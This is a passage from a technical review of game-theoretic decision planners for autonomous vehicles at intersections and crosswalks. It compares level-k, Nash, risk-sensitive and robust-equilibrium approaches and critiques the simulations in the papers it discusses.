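A maxmax driver always goes, so a level-1 AV that expects one gets −L by going and 1 by waiting, and even the tolerant AV waits. If two level-1 drivers who make this assumption meet, both wait, because each wrongly expects the other to go. Every road user in the level-k simulations in the taxonomy paper by Sarkar and colleagues reasons this way.

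If the designer instead assumes a maxmin level-0 driver, the same level-1 AV goes at every value of L. The level-0 assumption can therefore make an AV cautious or assertive even when its risk tolerance stays the same.

*Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) simulates vehicles at junctions without traffic lights. A level-0 vehicle plans as if all the others were standing still, which makes it aggressive. A level-1 vehicle assumes the others are level-0 and so drives cautiously, while a level-2 vehicle assumes they are level-1 and drives aggressively. All the vehicles use the same reward function, with a weight of 1,000 on avoiding a collision and 1 on speed, so the aggressive ones go ahead only because they predict that the others will yield, not because they give collisions less weight.

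In these simulations, level-1 and level-2 vehicles generally resolved conflicts with each other. Level-1 vehicles sometimes deadlocked with other level-1 vehicles, and level-2 vehicles sometimes collided with other level-2 vehicles. In 2,000 runs of each combination, with random starting positions, the success rate was lowest for a level-2 vehicle among other level-2 vehicles.

If a level-0 driver always goes, a level-1 driver waits, a level-2 driver goes and a level-3 driver waits, so driving does not become steadily bolder or more careful as the level rises. *Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts* (2018) reports that level-0 and level-2 drivers behave similarly, and *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) leaves out level-2 drivers for this reason.

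### Estimating the other driver's level

An AV that assumes the wrong level for another vehicle can deadlock or crash, so some planners estimate that level during the encounter. The adaptive planner by Tian and colleagues compares each vehicle's latest move with what a level-1 and a level-2 vehicle would have done, and increases its belief in the level that matches better. With their settings, one matching move raises a belief from 50% to about 62%. The planner then responds to whichever level is more likely.

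The level-k planner in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* instead averages over the possible levels, weighted by its beliefs. With averaging, risk tolerance can change the AV's decision. Suppose the AV in the crossing game believes there is a 40% chance that the other driver is level-2 and will go, and a 60% chance that the driver is level-1 and will wait. An AV that responds only to the likelier level goes, even if L is 20. Among AVs that average, only the tolerant one goes, because 40% is above the thresholds of the other two.

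The estimate can also be wrong when a vehicle stops to follow a right-of-way rule. In one of that paper's simulations, a vehicle with priority over a left-turning vehicle stopped to let a third vehicle pass. The left-turning vehicle took this as a sign of a conservative driver and cut in front, but the stopped vehicle would have used its priority if it had not had to yield to the third.

### Level-0 drivers who react

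In their cognitive hierarchy paper, Sarkar and colleagues doubt that drivers limit themselves to rules as simple as maxmax in an encounter that lasts several seconds. They model level-0 drivers, the accommodating and non-accommodating drivers mentioned earlier, as automata with two states, wait and proceed, and a condition for switching between them. An accommodating driver waits as long as some way of waiting meets the safety threshold γ, and a non-accommodating driver proceeds as long as some way of proceeding meets it.

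Both automata account only for the driver's own safety, not the other driver's goals, so they still count as level-0. But they react to the other vehicle, because its movement changes which options are safe.

A level-1 agent starts out believing that γ could be anything from −1 to 1, and narrows the range as it watches. Suppose it takes the other driver to be non-accommodating. If that driver waits, even the safest way of proceeding must have failed to exceed γ. If the driver proceeds, at least one way must have exceeded it. The value of γ is therefore:

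- at least as high as the safest way of proceeding at every moment when the driver waited
- lower than the safest way of proceeding at every moment when the driver proceeded

For example, suppose the driver waits when the safest way of proceeding has a safety of −0.2, waits again at 0.1 and proceeds at 0.6. Then γ is at least 0.1 and below 0.6. Of the five values the paper uses in its experiments, only 0.5 fits. If the driver later waited at 0.7, no value of γ would fit, and the level-1 agent would have to reject the hypothesis of a non-accommodating driver with a fixed threshold.

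An accommodating driver's choice shows whether the safest way of waiting met the threshold. It did if the driver waited, and it did not if the driver proceeded. The inequalities printed in the paper are reversed for this driver, which contradicts the paper's own description.

The level-1 agent keeps every combination of automaton and threshold that fits the moves so far. According to the paper's formula, it then looks for the best outcome over its own actions and all the actions those combinations allow the other driver, which is maxmax again. In the crossing game, such an AV would go at every L until evidence ruled out the other driver waiting.

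The paper's simulations are consistent with this. In a scenario where a vehicle tries to merge into a turn lane just before an intersection, level-1 agents using the automata model crashed in 5.2% of runs, compared with 2.6% for level-1 agents that assumed a maxmax level-0 driver. Sarkar and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the second group driving conservatively because they always expected a maxmax driver. Neither kind of agent crashed in the other two scenarios. A more realistic level-0 model does not necessarily make an AV safer, since assuming an unrealistically aggressive driver provides a margin for error.

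The automata are also very flexible, because drivers can switch from one to the other, for example out of impatience, and the paper doesn't specify when they do. Together, the two automata can account for every decision in the paper's traffic recordings, but this is weak evidence for the model if an unexplained switch can account for any move that doesn't fit.

### Is level-0 arbitrary?

The usual argument for level-k reasoning over equilibrium is that it assumes less about drivers. The standard argument for equilibrium relies on common knowledge of rationality, meaning that both drivers are rational, both know this, both know that the other knows it, and so on. A level-1 AV needs only a belief about how the other driver behaves. Level-1 reasoning also gives it a single best action, apart from ties, whereas the crossing game has three equilibria.

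Sarkar and colleagues object that, under level-k reasoning, the AV and other road users must still agree on what kind of reasoning everyone is using. Deciding who has which level is much like deciding who leads. If level-0 drivers are assumed to be maxmax, a level-2 AV and a level-1 driver reach the equilibrium in which the AV goes first, but they deadlock if both are level-1 and both go if both are level-2.

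A more serious objection is that the modeller can get almost any result by choosing the level-0 behaviour. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018) points out that all these iterative models rely on specifying a level-0 behaviour. In the table above, changing one assumption makes even the cautious AV go.

One answer is to estimate level-0 behaviour from data, as Wright and Leyton-Brown did with 13,863 choices from ten laboratory studies. The best of their simple models combined maxmax, maxmin, a preference for equal payoffs and a preference for the action that would be best if both players chose it. The preference for equal payoffs had by far the largest weight. In all three iterative models they tested, this level-0 model predicted choices much better than random level-0 play did. In the crossing game, the payoffs are equal when both drivers wait and, if L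 is 5, when both go, so the preference for equal payoffs would be a poor guide to who should yield.

More recent work supports simple level-0 rules. In *ElementaryNet*, D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on 26,553 choices from twelve studies. They showed that the level-0 part of GameNet, a leading model, could compute a noisy best response to a maxmax opponent, which is level-1 reasoning. They then built a network that provably cannot reason this way. It predicted badly by itself but matched GameNet once they added one level of strategic reasoning, even when they restricted it to the payoff information behind existing rules such as maxmax and maxmin. Adding a second or third level made its predictions worse, possibly through overfitting.

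The data do not determine how many people are level-0, though. Wright and Leyton-Brown's median estimate of the level-0 share was 37% when they modeled level-0 play as random and 65% when they modeled it using eight features of the payoffs. Tian and colleagues, citing other experiments, assume that most people are level-1 or level-2, and leave level-0 vehicles out of their simulated traffic. A planner's estimate of how deeply drivers reason therefore depends on how its designers define level-0 behavior.

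Level-k reasoning also assumes that higher-level players correctly anticipate level-0 behaviour. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe an experiment by Burchardi and Penczynski that supports this assumption. Pairs of teammates sent each other written arguments for a choice in a number-guessing game. The more strategic players imagined level-0 behaviour very similar to what others actually proposed.

But people's level-0 behaviour may differ between situations. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden compared three games in which every action was strategically equivalent, so a level-0 rule based only on payoffs should give the same behaviour in each. Their data ruled out players having both the same level-0 behaviour and the same distribution of levels in all three games. If drivers are similar, a level-0 model fitted to left turns could fail at a crosswalk even if the payoffs were identical.

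## A simulation comparing Nash and level-k planners across risk tolerances

The crossing game gives each driver a single move, so neither can start to go and then back down. In their taxonomy paper, Sarkar and colleagues gave simulated road users several moves each, solved the same encounters with a Nash planner and a level-k planner, and varied the risk tolerance of both sides. To compare the planners, they first had to classify the behaviour each one produced.

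### Two dimensions of behaviour

The taxonomy classifies road users by how they first respond to the right of way and by whether they then change their movement in reaction to the other road user. It calls those who change their movement responsive and the rest unresponsive.

A road user with priority who starts to go shows adherence. An unresponsive pedestrian on a crosswalk keeps the same pace when a car begins to turn across their path. A responsive pedestrian may slow down, stop, or hurry to clear the way.

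Relinquishment means waiting despite having priority. If the other road user waits too, a responsive road user takes the priority back and goes, while an unresponsive one keeps waiting.

A road user who goes without priority commits a violation. If the other road user insists on its priority, a responsive violator changes course, and an unresponsive one carries on.

Hard acceleration at the start is called assertive adherence when the driver has priority and an aggressive violation when the driver doesn't, though the driving may be identical. Either side can also resolve a conflict by taking a different route, as the pedestrian did who ended a deadlock by walking behind the car. Sarkar and colleagues call this flexible path execution.

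Sarkar's 2022 thesis suggests that regulators could use the taxonomy to check which categories of behaviour planners produce, while manufacturers keep the planners themselves secret. Existing safety frameworks mostly limit what a vehicle may do from moment to moment, so they can miss a plan that only becomes dangerous several seconds later. The taxonomy covers only fixed conflict points, so it excludes lane changes.

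### How a sequence of moves is sorted

The planner outputs a series of trajectories, each belonging to a wait (W) or proceed (P) manoeuvre. Sarkar and colleagues classify a road user by the order of these manoeuvres.

| Moves | Road user with right of way | Road user without it |
|---|---|---|
| Only W | Unresponsive relinquishment | Unresponsive adherence |
| W first, P at some later point | Responsive relinquishment | Responsive adherence |
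| Only P | Unresponsive adherence | Unresponsive violation |
| P first, W at some later point | Responsive adherence | Responsive violation |

For example, a pedestrian with priority who plays P, W, P starts to cross, stops for a turning car and then continues, which is responsive adherence. A car without priority that plays W, W, P waits and then turns, which is also responsive adherence. If the car had priority, the same sequence would be responsive relinquishment.

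This method misclassifies some responsive road users. A pedestrian who speeds up to clear the way for a car is responsive by definition, but counts as unresponsive because they play P, P, P. The same happens to both New York drivers described at the start of this report, because neither of them waits. The left-turning driver speeds up to avoid getting stuck, and the right-turning driver accelerates hard and then eases off. Sarkar and colleagues note that a finer method could use the trajectories, for example by setting limits on acceleration.

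The method also records only what a road user did, so a driver who was ready to brake but never had to gets the same label as one who would have kept going regardless.

### The set-up

Sarkar and colleagues simulated two encounters at the New York City intersection. In one, a pedestrian with the right of way has just started to cross when a car needs to turn right across the crosswalk. In the other, a right-turning car with the right of way has just begun its turn when an oncoming car needs to turn left into the same street.

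The two road users choose their trajectories at the same time, every 1.3 seconds over 4 seconds, so each makes three decisions. Pedestrians start at 1.3 to 1.8 metres per second and vehicles at 1 to 12. Each road user has one of five risk tolerances, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, and knows the other's. The threshold rule combines safety and progress into one score. Going against the right of way lowers the safety value by 0.25.

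The simulation included 1,250 pedestrian-vehicle games and 2,500 vehicle-vehicle games. The two sides' risk tolerances can be combined in 25 ways, which implies 50 starting conditions for the pedestrian-vehicle games and 100 for the vehicle-vehicle games.

The Nash planner looks for a subgame perfect ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.1. In the level-k planner, every road user is level-1, assumes the other is a maxmax level-0 agent, and chooses by quantal response with a precision of 1.

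Sarkar and colleagues chose the looser form of Nash equilibrium so that both planners would allow for imperfect decisions, but the two planners allow for very different amounts of error. The Nash planner rules out any choice that lowers a player's score by more than 0.1. At a precision of 1, a level-k player choosing between two actions whose scores differ by 1 has a 27% probability of picking the worse one. Sarkar and colleagues don't specify whether the simulation drew moves at random from these probabilities or took the most likely one. If it drew them at random, some of the difference between the planners could come from noise rather than from how the players reason about each other.

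### Where the planners disagreed

In the pedestrian encounter, the level-k planner's most common result was that the pedestrian kept walking while the car kept waiting. This happened in about 30% of its games but in fewer than 10% of the Nash planner's. Sarkar and colleagues call this result arguably ideal because the pedestrian has the right of way.

The figure covers only games in which the car waited at all three decisions, so the Nash planner did not necessarily go wrong in the other 90%. If the pedestrian walked steadily and the car moved off at its last decision, the game falls into a different category, even though both may have obeyed the rules.

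With either planner, it was also common for both sides to wait for each other throughout the pedestrian encounter, and for the right-turning car in the vehicle encounter to give up its priority while the left-turning car went. The Nash planner produced more games than the level-k planner in which the right-turning car started, then waited because the left-turning car kept coming.

Based on the crossing game, we would expect more deadlock from the level-k planner, since two level-1 AVs that expect maxmax drivers both wait there, whether L is 1, 5 or 20. But the simulation includes bolder road users. A pedestrian with a risk tolerance of 1 ignores safety unless it is at its worst, so going can be the better choice even if the pedestrian expects the car to go too. This resembles an AV with an L below −1, for which going is dominant. A car with a lower risk tolerance would still wait for such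 a pedestrian, producing the ideal outcome. This could plausibly explain part of the 30%, but Sarkar and colleagues do not test it.

The threshold rule may also help explain the frequent violations. The penalty for ignoring the right of way is subtracted from the safety score, which rarely affects a bold driver's choice. For a driver with a risk tolerance of 1, the penalty changes nothing unless the safety score for going is already −0.75 or lower. It always counts for a driver with a risk tolerance of −1, who ranks every action by safety. The simulation therefore makes bold drivers nearly indifferent to priority, which may not be true of real bold drivers.

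### Unresponsive behaviour without distraction

Under both planners, road users with the right of way were more often unresponsive than responsive. Nobody in the simulation was distracted, although an unresponsive pedestrian could look that way. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that ignoring the other road user's movement is sometimes the best strategy. For instance, a pedestrian may keep walking because they expect the driver to notice and stop.

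Six of the eight possible sequences of three decisions count as responsive, so the result is not simply due to there being more ways to be unresponsive. But the simulation's assumptions do make this result more likely. People often change course because the other person has surprised them, and there are few surprises in a Nash equilibrium with known risk tolerances, because each player can work out in advance what the other will do.

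This also makes the responsive games under the Nash planner harder to interpret. An equilibrium player that starts a right turn and then waits for a violator would have foreseen the violation and planned the stop, perhaps to gain a few metres first, even though it looks like a change of mind.

### Why responsive adherence peaks

In the level-k games, pedestrians with a higher risk tolerance were more likely to keep walking throughout and less likely to keep waiting. This follows almost directly from the model, because a higher risk tolerance lowers the level of safety at which a pedestrian starts to care about progress. The paper breaks down pedestrians' behaviour by risk tolerance only for the level-k planner, so it doesn't show whether risk tolerance has a weaker effect on a player's own moves under Nash equilibrium, as it does in the crossing game.

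For the vehicle encounter, Sarkar and colleagues looked at games in which the left-turning car violated the right of way and did not back down. As the right-turning car's risk tolerance rose, it became more likely to keep going too, but its probability of starting and then waiting was highest at −0.5 and lower on either side.

A driver that starts and then waits must be bold enough to start and cautious enough to stop. The threshold rule can produce this behavior, as these invented numbers illustrate. At the first decision, going has a safety score of 0.6 and waiting has 0.9. Once the other car has pulled out, the scores fall to 0.1 for going and 0.7 for waiting. The progress scores are 0.8 for going and 0.2 for waiting at both decisions. For simplicity, the driver treats each decision separately.

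| Risk tolerance | Safety must exceed | First decision | After the other car pulls out | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 (impossible) | Wait | Wait | Unresponsive relinquishment |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | Go | Wait | Responsive adherence |
| 0 | 0 | Go | Go | Unresponsive adherence |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Go | Go | Unresponsive adherence |
| 1 | −1 | Go | Go | Unresponsive adherence |

The peak at −0.5 occurs among fairly cautious drivers. Sarkar and colleagues describe this value as medium risk tolerance, but it is the second most cautious of the five values on a scale from −1 to 1.

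The peak's position also depends on how dangerous the encounter is. If going had a safety of −0.2 after the other car pulled out, the driver with a risk tolerance of 0 would stop too. At −0.7, the driver with a risk tolerance of 0.5 would also stop. The peak could therefore be at a higher risk tolerance in a simulation with more close calls.

The peak is also uncertain because −0.5 is the only value that the flaw in the threshold rule affects. In the example, if waiting made progress of only 0.05, the driver with −0.5 would keep going after the other car pulled out, because the rule would compare that 0.05 with a safety of 0.1. The flaw could have lowered the peak by keeping drivers moving when they should have stopped, or raised it by getting them to start when they should have waited. Running the games again with a corrected rule would show how the flaw affected the peak.

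### Known risk tolerances

The simulation probably makes the Nash planner look better than it would on the road, because it gives the AV and the pedestrian each other's risk tolerance, which neither would know in real traffic. In the merging scenario from the cognitive hierarchy paper by Sarkar and colleagues, level-1 agents that had to infer the other driver's type crashed in 5.2% of runs, while agents using two relaxed versions of Nash equilibrium crashed in 0.7% and 2.2%. Sarkar suggests that the equilibrium models did better because they were given the types and so could not get them wrong.

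The effect of risk tolerance also depends on whether players know each other's types. A bold pedestrian can make a car wait only if the driver knows, or can see, that the pedestrian is bold. A driver who assumes that everyone has moderate risk tolerance will treat bold and cautious pedestrians the same until they move.

### Starting conditions and chance

The 30% and 10% are shares of the games in a grid, not estimates of how often anything happens in traffic. The grid gives every pair of risk tolerances equal weight, so a pair of road users both at −1 counts as much as a pair both at 0. It also includes vehicles at 12 metres per second (43 kilometres per hour), which is fast for a car about to turn. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car at that speed needs 18 metres to stop, while a car at 1 metre per second needs about 12 centimetres. Adding more fast cars to the grid would change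 how often the car waits under either planner.

Kataria and colleagues found that a small change in starting conditions can break a deadlock under Nash equilibrium. In simulation, the cars that had deadlocked from a symmetric start settled on an order when one started at 0.4 metres per second and the other at rest. The physical cars also settled on an order when one started 1.2 metres from the intersection and the other 1.0 metre away.

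Sarkar and colleagues give no error bars, and mark the question about them as not applicable in the paper's checklist. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 30% and under 10%. Even if each of the 50 starting conditions in the pedestrian encounter counted as one observation, the standard error on the 30% would be about 6.5 percentage points. The evidence for the peak at −0.5 is weaker, because it comes from a subset of the vehicle games divided among five risk tolerances. A larger problem in both cases is that error bars would not show how the results would change with different speeds, penalties or values of ε.

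The 4-second limit also matters because a pedestrian walking at 1.3 to 1.8 metres per second covers about 5 to 7 metres in that time, which may not be the whole crossing. Someone who waits for 4 seconds and then walks counts as unresponsive, although most people would consider that person patient on a real street.

### Which Nash equilibrium?

Like the crossing game, these encounters can have several equilibria. Rahmani and colleagues list choosing between them as another problem for game-theoretic models of driving. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) notes that the equilibrium a solver reaches depends on the solver's parameters and starting point.

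Sarkar and colleagues don't state how they chose among equilibria when a game had several, and an ε of 0.1 can only increase the number of equilibria. The ideal outcome could therefore have been rare under the Nash planner because of their selection method rather than Nash equilibrium itself. A rule that favoured the road user with priority might have closed much of the gap.

Kataria and colleagues, by contrast, specify a rule. Their Nash planner adds both cars' speed and effort costs, counts the collision cost once, and picks the pair of actions with the lowest total. In their game, that pair is always an equilibrium. The rule is easy to check, but it didn't prevent the deadlock.

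### The missing Stackelberg planner

The simulation has no Stackelberg planner, although one would suit both encounters. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, notes that the right equilibrium model depends on whether an encounter is closer to simultaneous negotiation or sequential commitment. In both encounters, the road user with priority has already started to move. If that counts as a commitment, the pedestrian leads and the car follows. In the crossing game, this order produces the ideal outcome at every L, as long as the follower is certain to yield.

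Kataria and colleagues compared Nash and Stackelberg planners but didn't vary the weight on collisions. Neither experiment shows whether assigning a leader makes risk tolerance irrelevant when vehicles have several moves and can still revise their decisions.

### Inferring risk tolerance from responsiveness

Sarkar and colleagues recommend that an AV use its observations to form a hypothesis about the other road user, taking into account that someone who responds may have a lower risk tolerance than someone who doesn't.

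The advice works best in its original situation, where a driver with priority has started to go and another driver is violating that priority. It fails if the AV applies it to everyone, because the most cautious drivers in the simulation never start and so are also unresponsive. An AV that looked only at responsiveness would group them with the boldest drivers, so it needs to look at a driver's first move before the reaction.

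*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analyses a virtual reality experiment in which 50 licensed drivers met three types of AV at an intersection. One type always yielded, one never yielded, and one decided in response to the human, using a model trained on human drivers. The AVs matched the participant's speed on the approach so that both arrived at about the same time.

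Human drivers with the right of way crossed first in 61 of 75 trials with the AV that always yielded, 52 of 75 with the AV that responded, and 4 of 74 with the AV that never yielded. The drivers in the last group came from the same pool of participants as those in the first, but an observer who saw only the last group would think them very timid.

In one of these scenarios, the fitted model has the human braking when the yielding or responsive AV is close but accelerating when the AV that never yields crosses in front. Broaddus and colleagues attribute this to the AV clearing the intersection so quickly that the driver has no need to brake. The taxonomy's method would classify a driver who never braked as unresponsive, and so as a risk-taker. The results therefore show that an AV's own behaviour affects the evidence it would use to infer someone's risk tolerance. Broaddus and colleagues fitted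 one model to each group of trials rather than to each driver, so they didn't measure how much individuals differ.

The share of bold drivers also matters, because the simulation includes equal numbers of each type and a real street doesn't. Suppose 90% of drivers have a risk tolerance of −0.5 and 10% have a risk tolerance of 1. When another car cuts in, 80% of the bold drivers keep going, and so do 20% of the careful ones, because they haven't noticed the car or expect it to stop. Out of 100 drivers, 18 careful ones and 8 bold ones keep going, so an unresponsive driver is still more likely to be careful. Responding is a much more reliable sign of a driver's type, since 72 of the 74 drivers who respond are careful. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever bold drivers are rare and careful drivers are sometimes inattentive.

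An inference about a driver may be correct only for a time. Sarkar cites an observational study by Ellison and colleagues, which found that driving varies much more between drivers than within one driver, but that place and time still significantly affect how the same person drives.

An AV can often plan its next few seconds without determining why someone is unresponsive. If a pedestrian keeps walking, the AV should let them cross, whether they are bold or looking at a phone. The greater danger is that the AV classifies someone as cautious because they slow down, and then goes, because they may be slowing down only to check that it has stopped.

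## Planners that build risk attitude or robustness into the solution

A designer can make a planner more cautious by changing its payoffs, for example by raising the conflict loss L. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Decision Making for Multiple Vehicles at Roundabout*, Pruekprasert, Dubut and colleagues (2019) vary the payoffs through each vehicle's aggressiveness, which is how much it values speed over safety. Each vehicle estimates the aggressiveness of the others and uses the Nash equilibrium of the resulting game to predict what they will do. A designer can instead keep the payoffs fixed and change how the planner evaluates uncertainty about the other road user.

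In a single decision, the two methods can be hard to tell apart. The middling AV in the crossing game (L = 5) goes if the other driver's probability of going is below 33%. If it evaluates both actions using the entropic risk measure with ρ = 0.25, the threshold falls to about 16%, the same as for a risk-neutral AV with L ≈ 14. With ρ = −0.25, the threshold rises to about 53%.

A risk attitude and a change in payoffs have different effects when nothing is uncertain. The entropic value of a certain payoff is the payoff itself, so at any ρ the AV waits for a driver who is certain to go, and the crossing game keeps both of its pure equilibria. Changing the payoffs can remove one of these equilibria, as setting L below −1 does. A risk attitude can change the AV's choice only when something is uncertain, such as the vehicles' motion or the other driver's action or type.

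### A game between cars with different risk attitudes

Wang and colleagues model uncertainty in how the cars move. Each car's next position and speed depend on both cars' controls and on normally distributed noise. Each car minimises the entropic risk of its total cost. The risk parameter θ is positive for a risk-averse car and negative for a risk-seeking one, so a higher θ means a lower risk tolerance.

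The planner looks for a feedback Nash equilibrium, in which each car has a rule that sets its controls in every situation, and each rule is a best response to the other. An exact solution is intractable in general, so the planner approximates one:

1. Start with a rule for each car, or with zeros if there is none, and simulate the resulting motion.
2. Near that motion, approximate the dynamics with linear equations and the costs with quadratic ones.
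3. Solve the simplified game, working backwards from the last time step.
4. Simulate the new rules with the original dynamics. If the motion strays too far from the previous one, halve the size of the change and try again.
5. Repeat until the motion hardly changes.

The risk parameter acts in the third step. With only one position variable, let Z be the weight that future costs put on a deviation and W the variance of the noise. The planner then replaces Z with

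Z / (1 − θWZ)

If Z is 1 and W is 0.1, a θ of 5 doubles the weight and a θ of −5 cuts it by a third. When θ is 0, the noise drops out of the weight, so a risk-neutral car makes the same plan however noisy the motion is. Risk attitude therefore works in this planner like a change in payoffs that grows with the noise.

If θ reaches 10 in this example, the risk-adjusted cost is infinite whatever the car does. Wang and colleagues call this "neurotic breakdown". Their planner avoids it by halving θ until the problem has a solution, so a designer who set θ to 10 would get a car that plans with a θ of 5. If the noise variance doubled, the cost would also be infinite at a θ of 5.

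To test the planner, Wang and colleagues simulated two cars that would meet in the middle of an intersection if neither reacted. The costs penalised leaving the intended path, using the controls and getting too close to the other car. They varied each car's θ from −5 to 5, added random noise to the speeds and ran several simulations for each pair of values. A car yielded more often as its θ rose, and when both had the same θ, each yielded about half the time. Which car yielded depended on the difference between the two values rather than their level.

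Risk dominance also puts the more risk-tolerant driver first in the crossing game. But the solver starts from a single guess and finds one approximate equilibrium, so the yielding pattern may depend partly on that guess and the steps the solver takes from it.

*CPS*, a project poster by Mehr and Sadigh (2024), reproduces the times from two further tests, in which one car merges onto a highway or enters a roundabout. The comparison planner has the same risk attitude but treats the other car as an obstacle that doesn't react.

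| Test | θ of the entering car | Time with the game | Time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | −5 | 3.83 s | 3.91 s |
| Merge | 5 | 3.98 s | 4.20 s |
| Roundabout | −10 | 6.86 s | 9.65 s |
| Roundabout | 0 | 7.09 s | 14.07 s |
| Roundabout | 10 | 9.00 s | 16.37 s |

In the merge, the game saved less time than the standard deviation between runs. The roundabout results are much clearer and show that caution adds less time if the planner expects the other car to make room. With the game, the most risk-averse car took about 2 seconds longer than the most risk-seeking one, compared with nearly 7 seconds longer without it.

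These savings depend on each car knowing the other's θ. In the patent by Wang and colleagues, the vehicles send each other this value by radio. But since the more risk-seeking car tends to go first, a car could gain by reporting a lower θ than it has. Human drivers can't send a θ, and the original work did not address them.

### From driving style to a risk parameter

*Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, by Chandra, Wang and colleagues, fills this gap by estimating a human driver's θ from driving style. It uses an existing score, CMetric, which treats the traffic as a network, with vehicles as points and the distances between them as links. CMetric uses changes in this network to measure how much a driver speeds, overtakes and weaves.

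The researchers converted the score into θ using a straight line fitted to the scores of simulated cars with known θ values from −5 to 5. A person then used a keyboard to drive a simulated car on a highway. The researchers estimated the driver's θ from five seconds of driving, and the game planner used that estimate in a merge. In these merges, conservative drivers generally yielded to aggressive ones.

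The line gives the θ at which a simulated car would drive most like the person, which is not necessarily the person's attitude to uncertainty. Someone with ordinary risk tolerance who is late for work may also speed and overtake, because being late changes their payoffs. At an intersection, there may be no overtaking to observe, and five seconds may be most of the encounter.

Chandra and colleagues showed 27 people two clips of planned trajectories, one with θ = −2.4 and the other with θ = 3.7, and 26 correctly identified the first as more aggressive. This shows that large changes in θ visibly affect the trajectories, but it doesn't test whether an estimate of θ is right for a particular driver.

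They also measured what happens if the planner assumes that every human is risk-neutral. It may then get too close to an aggressive driver, or it and a conservative driver may each wait for the other to move. The largest error in the minimum distance between the cars was 4.25 centimetres, or 10%, so the gain from estimating θ was modest. The tests were also open-loop, so the human driver could not react to the planned merge.

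### Prospect theory in a level-k model

In *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, Tian and colleagues treat the other agent's choice of action as the source of uncertainty. Their agents reason at level 1 or 2, choose by quantal response, and use cumulative prospect theory to evaluate what the other agent might do.

The algorithm starts with a level-0 agent that tends to accommodate the level-1 agent's next action. For each action in each situation, the level-1 agent lists the level-0 agent's possible replies, distorts their probabilities according to prospect theory, and averages the distorted values of the present and future rewards. It repeats this calculation until the values converge, then converts them into action probabilities with a precision of 1. The level-2 agent does the same against the finished level-1 agent. Tian and colleagues prove that the values converge if every reward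 is at least 1.

They tested the model on a small grid representing a room with obstacles and two doors. Two agents moved at the same time, and each had to leave by its own door. A run succeeded if both got out without colliding or deadlocking. They ran each pairing of levels 100 times from random starting positions.

Without prospect theory, level-1 agents were aggressive because they expected the other agent to make room, and level-2 agents were cautious because they expected a level-1 agent to push ahead. Pairs of level-1 agents succeeded least often. Pairs with one agent of each level did best because each agent behaved as the other expected.

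Prospect theory made the level-1 agents more cautious and the level-2 agents bolder, although all had the same parameters. With the paper's probability weighting, a 90% chance of the better outcome counts as about 59%, and a 10% chance counts as about 20%. A level-1 agent that is fairly sure the other will yield therefore gives that chance too little weight, while a level-2 agent that thinks the other will probably not yield gives the chance of yielding too much.

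The success rate rose substantially when two level-1 agents met, but fell for the other two pairings. In one example, two level-2 agents avoided each other without prospect theory, but with it they waited for fewer steps and collided. These agents are therefore "risk-averse" or "risk-seeking" only for a given forecast. The same agent could wait for a pedestrian who will probably stop, yet risk going ahead of one who probably won't.

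No outcome counts as a loss in this model, so the results don't account for loss aversion, which might make level-2 agents less bold.

### Guarding against small departures from the equilibrium

A planner can also guard against unexpected behavior without modeling its cause. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) defines a strategically robust equilibrium, in which each player maximizes its worst-case payoff over all strategies within a distance ε of the other player's equilibrium strategy. This is a Nash equilibrium when ε is 0 and becomes maxmin play, with randomized strategies allowed, when ε is large enough to cover everything the other player could do.

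Optimal transport measures the distance between two sets of probabilities by how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one into the other. In the pedestrian example, all actions are equally far apart, so ε is the largest share of probability that can move. If the AV expects a pedestrian to wait and ε is 0.03, it allows for up to a 3% chance that the pedestrian crosses.

In the example, a father and daughter want to cross in front of an AV. They can wait or cross, and the AV can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop. If it maintains its speed and they cross, the AV gets −50 and the family −100. The penalty for a collision is much smaller if the AV decelerates, because emergency manoeuvres are still possible. If the family waits, the AV gains most by maintaining its speed and less by decelerating. It gets 0 whenever it stops. The family gains by crossing safely and loses a little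 by waiting.

This game has three Nash equilibria. In one, the AV maintains its speed and the family waits. In another, the AV stops and the family crosses. The third is mixed. Lanzetti and colleagues computed how the solutions change as ε rises:

| Robustness level ε | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.03 | Maintain and wait; stop and cross; mixed |
| 0.03 to 0.11 | Decelerate and wait; stop and cross; mixed |
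| 0.11 to 0.65 | Decelerate and wait |
| 0.66 and above | Stop and wait |

Decelerating is not part of a pure Nash equilibrium, because an AV certain that the family would wait would maintain its speed. But once 3% of families cross unexpectedly, decelerating gives the AV a payoff that is higher on average and less variable than maintaining its speed does. At the highest robustness levels, the AV stops and the family waits, so neither proceeds.

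When a family has the right of way at a crosswalk, an AV should stop and let them cross. Lanzetti and colleagues call decelerating past a waiting family the natural solution and suggest that most human drivers would choose it. The equilibrium in which the AV stops and the family crosses disappears at an ε of 0.11 because the family, with a payoff of −100 at stake, guards against an AV that fails to stop. The robust solution lets the AV go first because the payoffs don't account for right of way.

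The crossing game shows the same tendency. If both sides use the same ε, each pure equilibrium survives up to a limit:

| AV's conflict loss L | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AV goes first | up to 60% | up to 33% | up to 12.5% |
| The other driver goes first | up to 33% | up to 33% | up to 33% |

The limits in the first row are the AV's thresholds from the original game. At an ε of 20%, the cautious AV has to go second, and at 40%, the tolerant AV has to go first. L determines who yields here, in the same direction as under risk dominance, although it did not in the pure Nash equilibria. Robustness favours the side with less to lose from a conflict, usually the car on a real crosswalk.

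### Guarding against the worst type of driver

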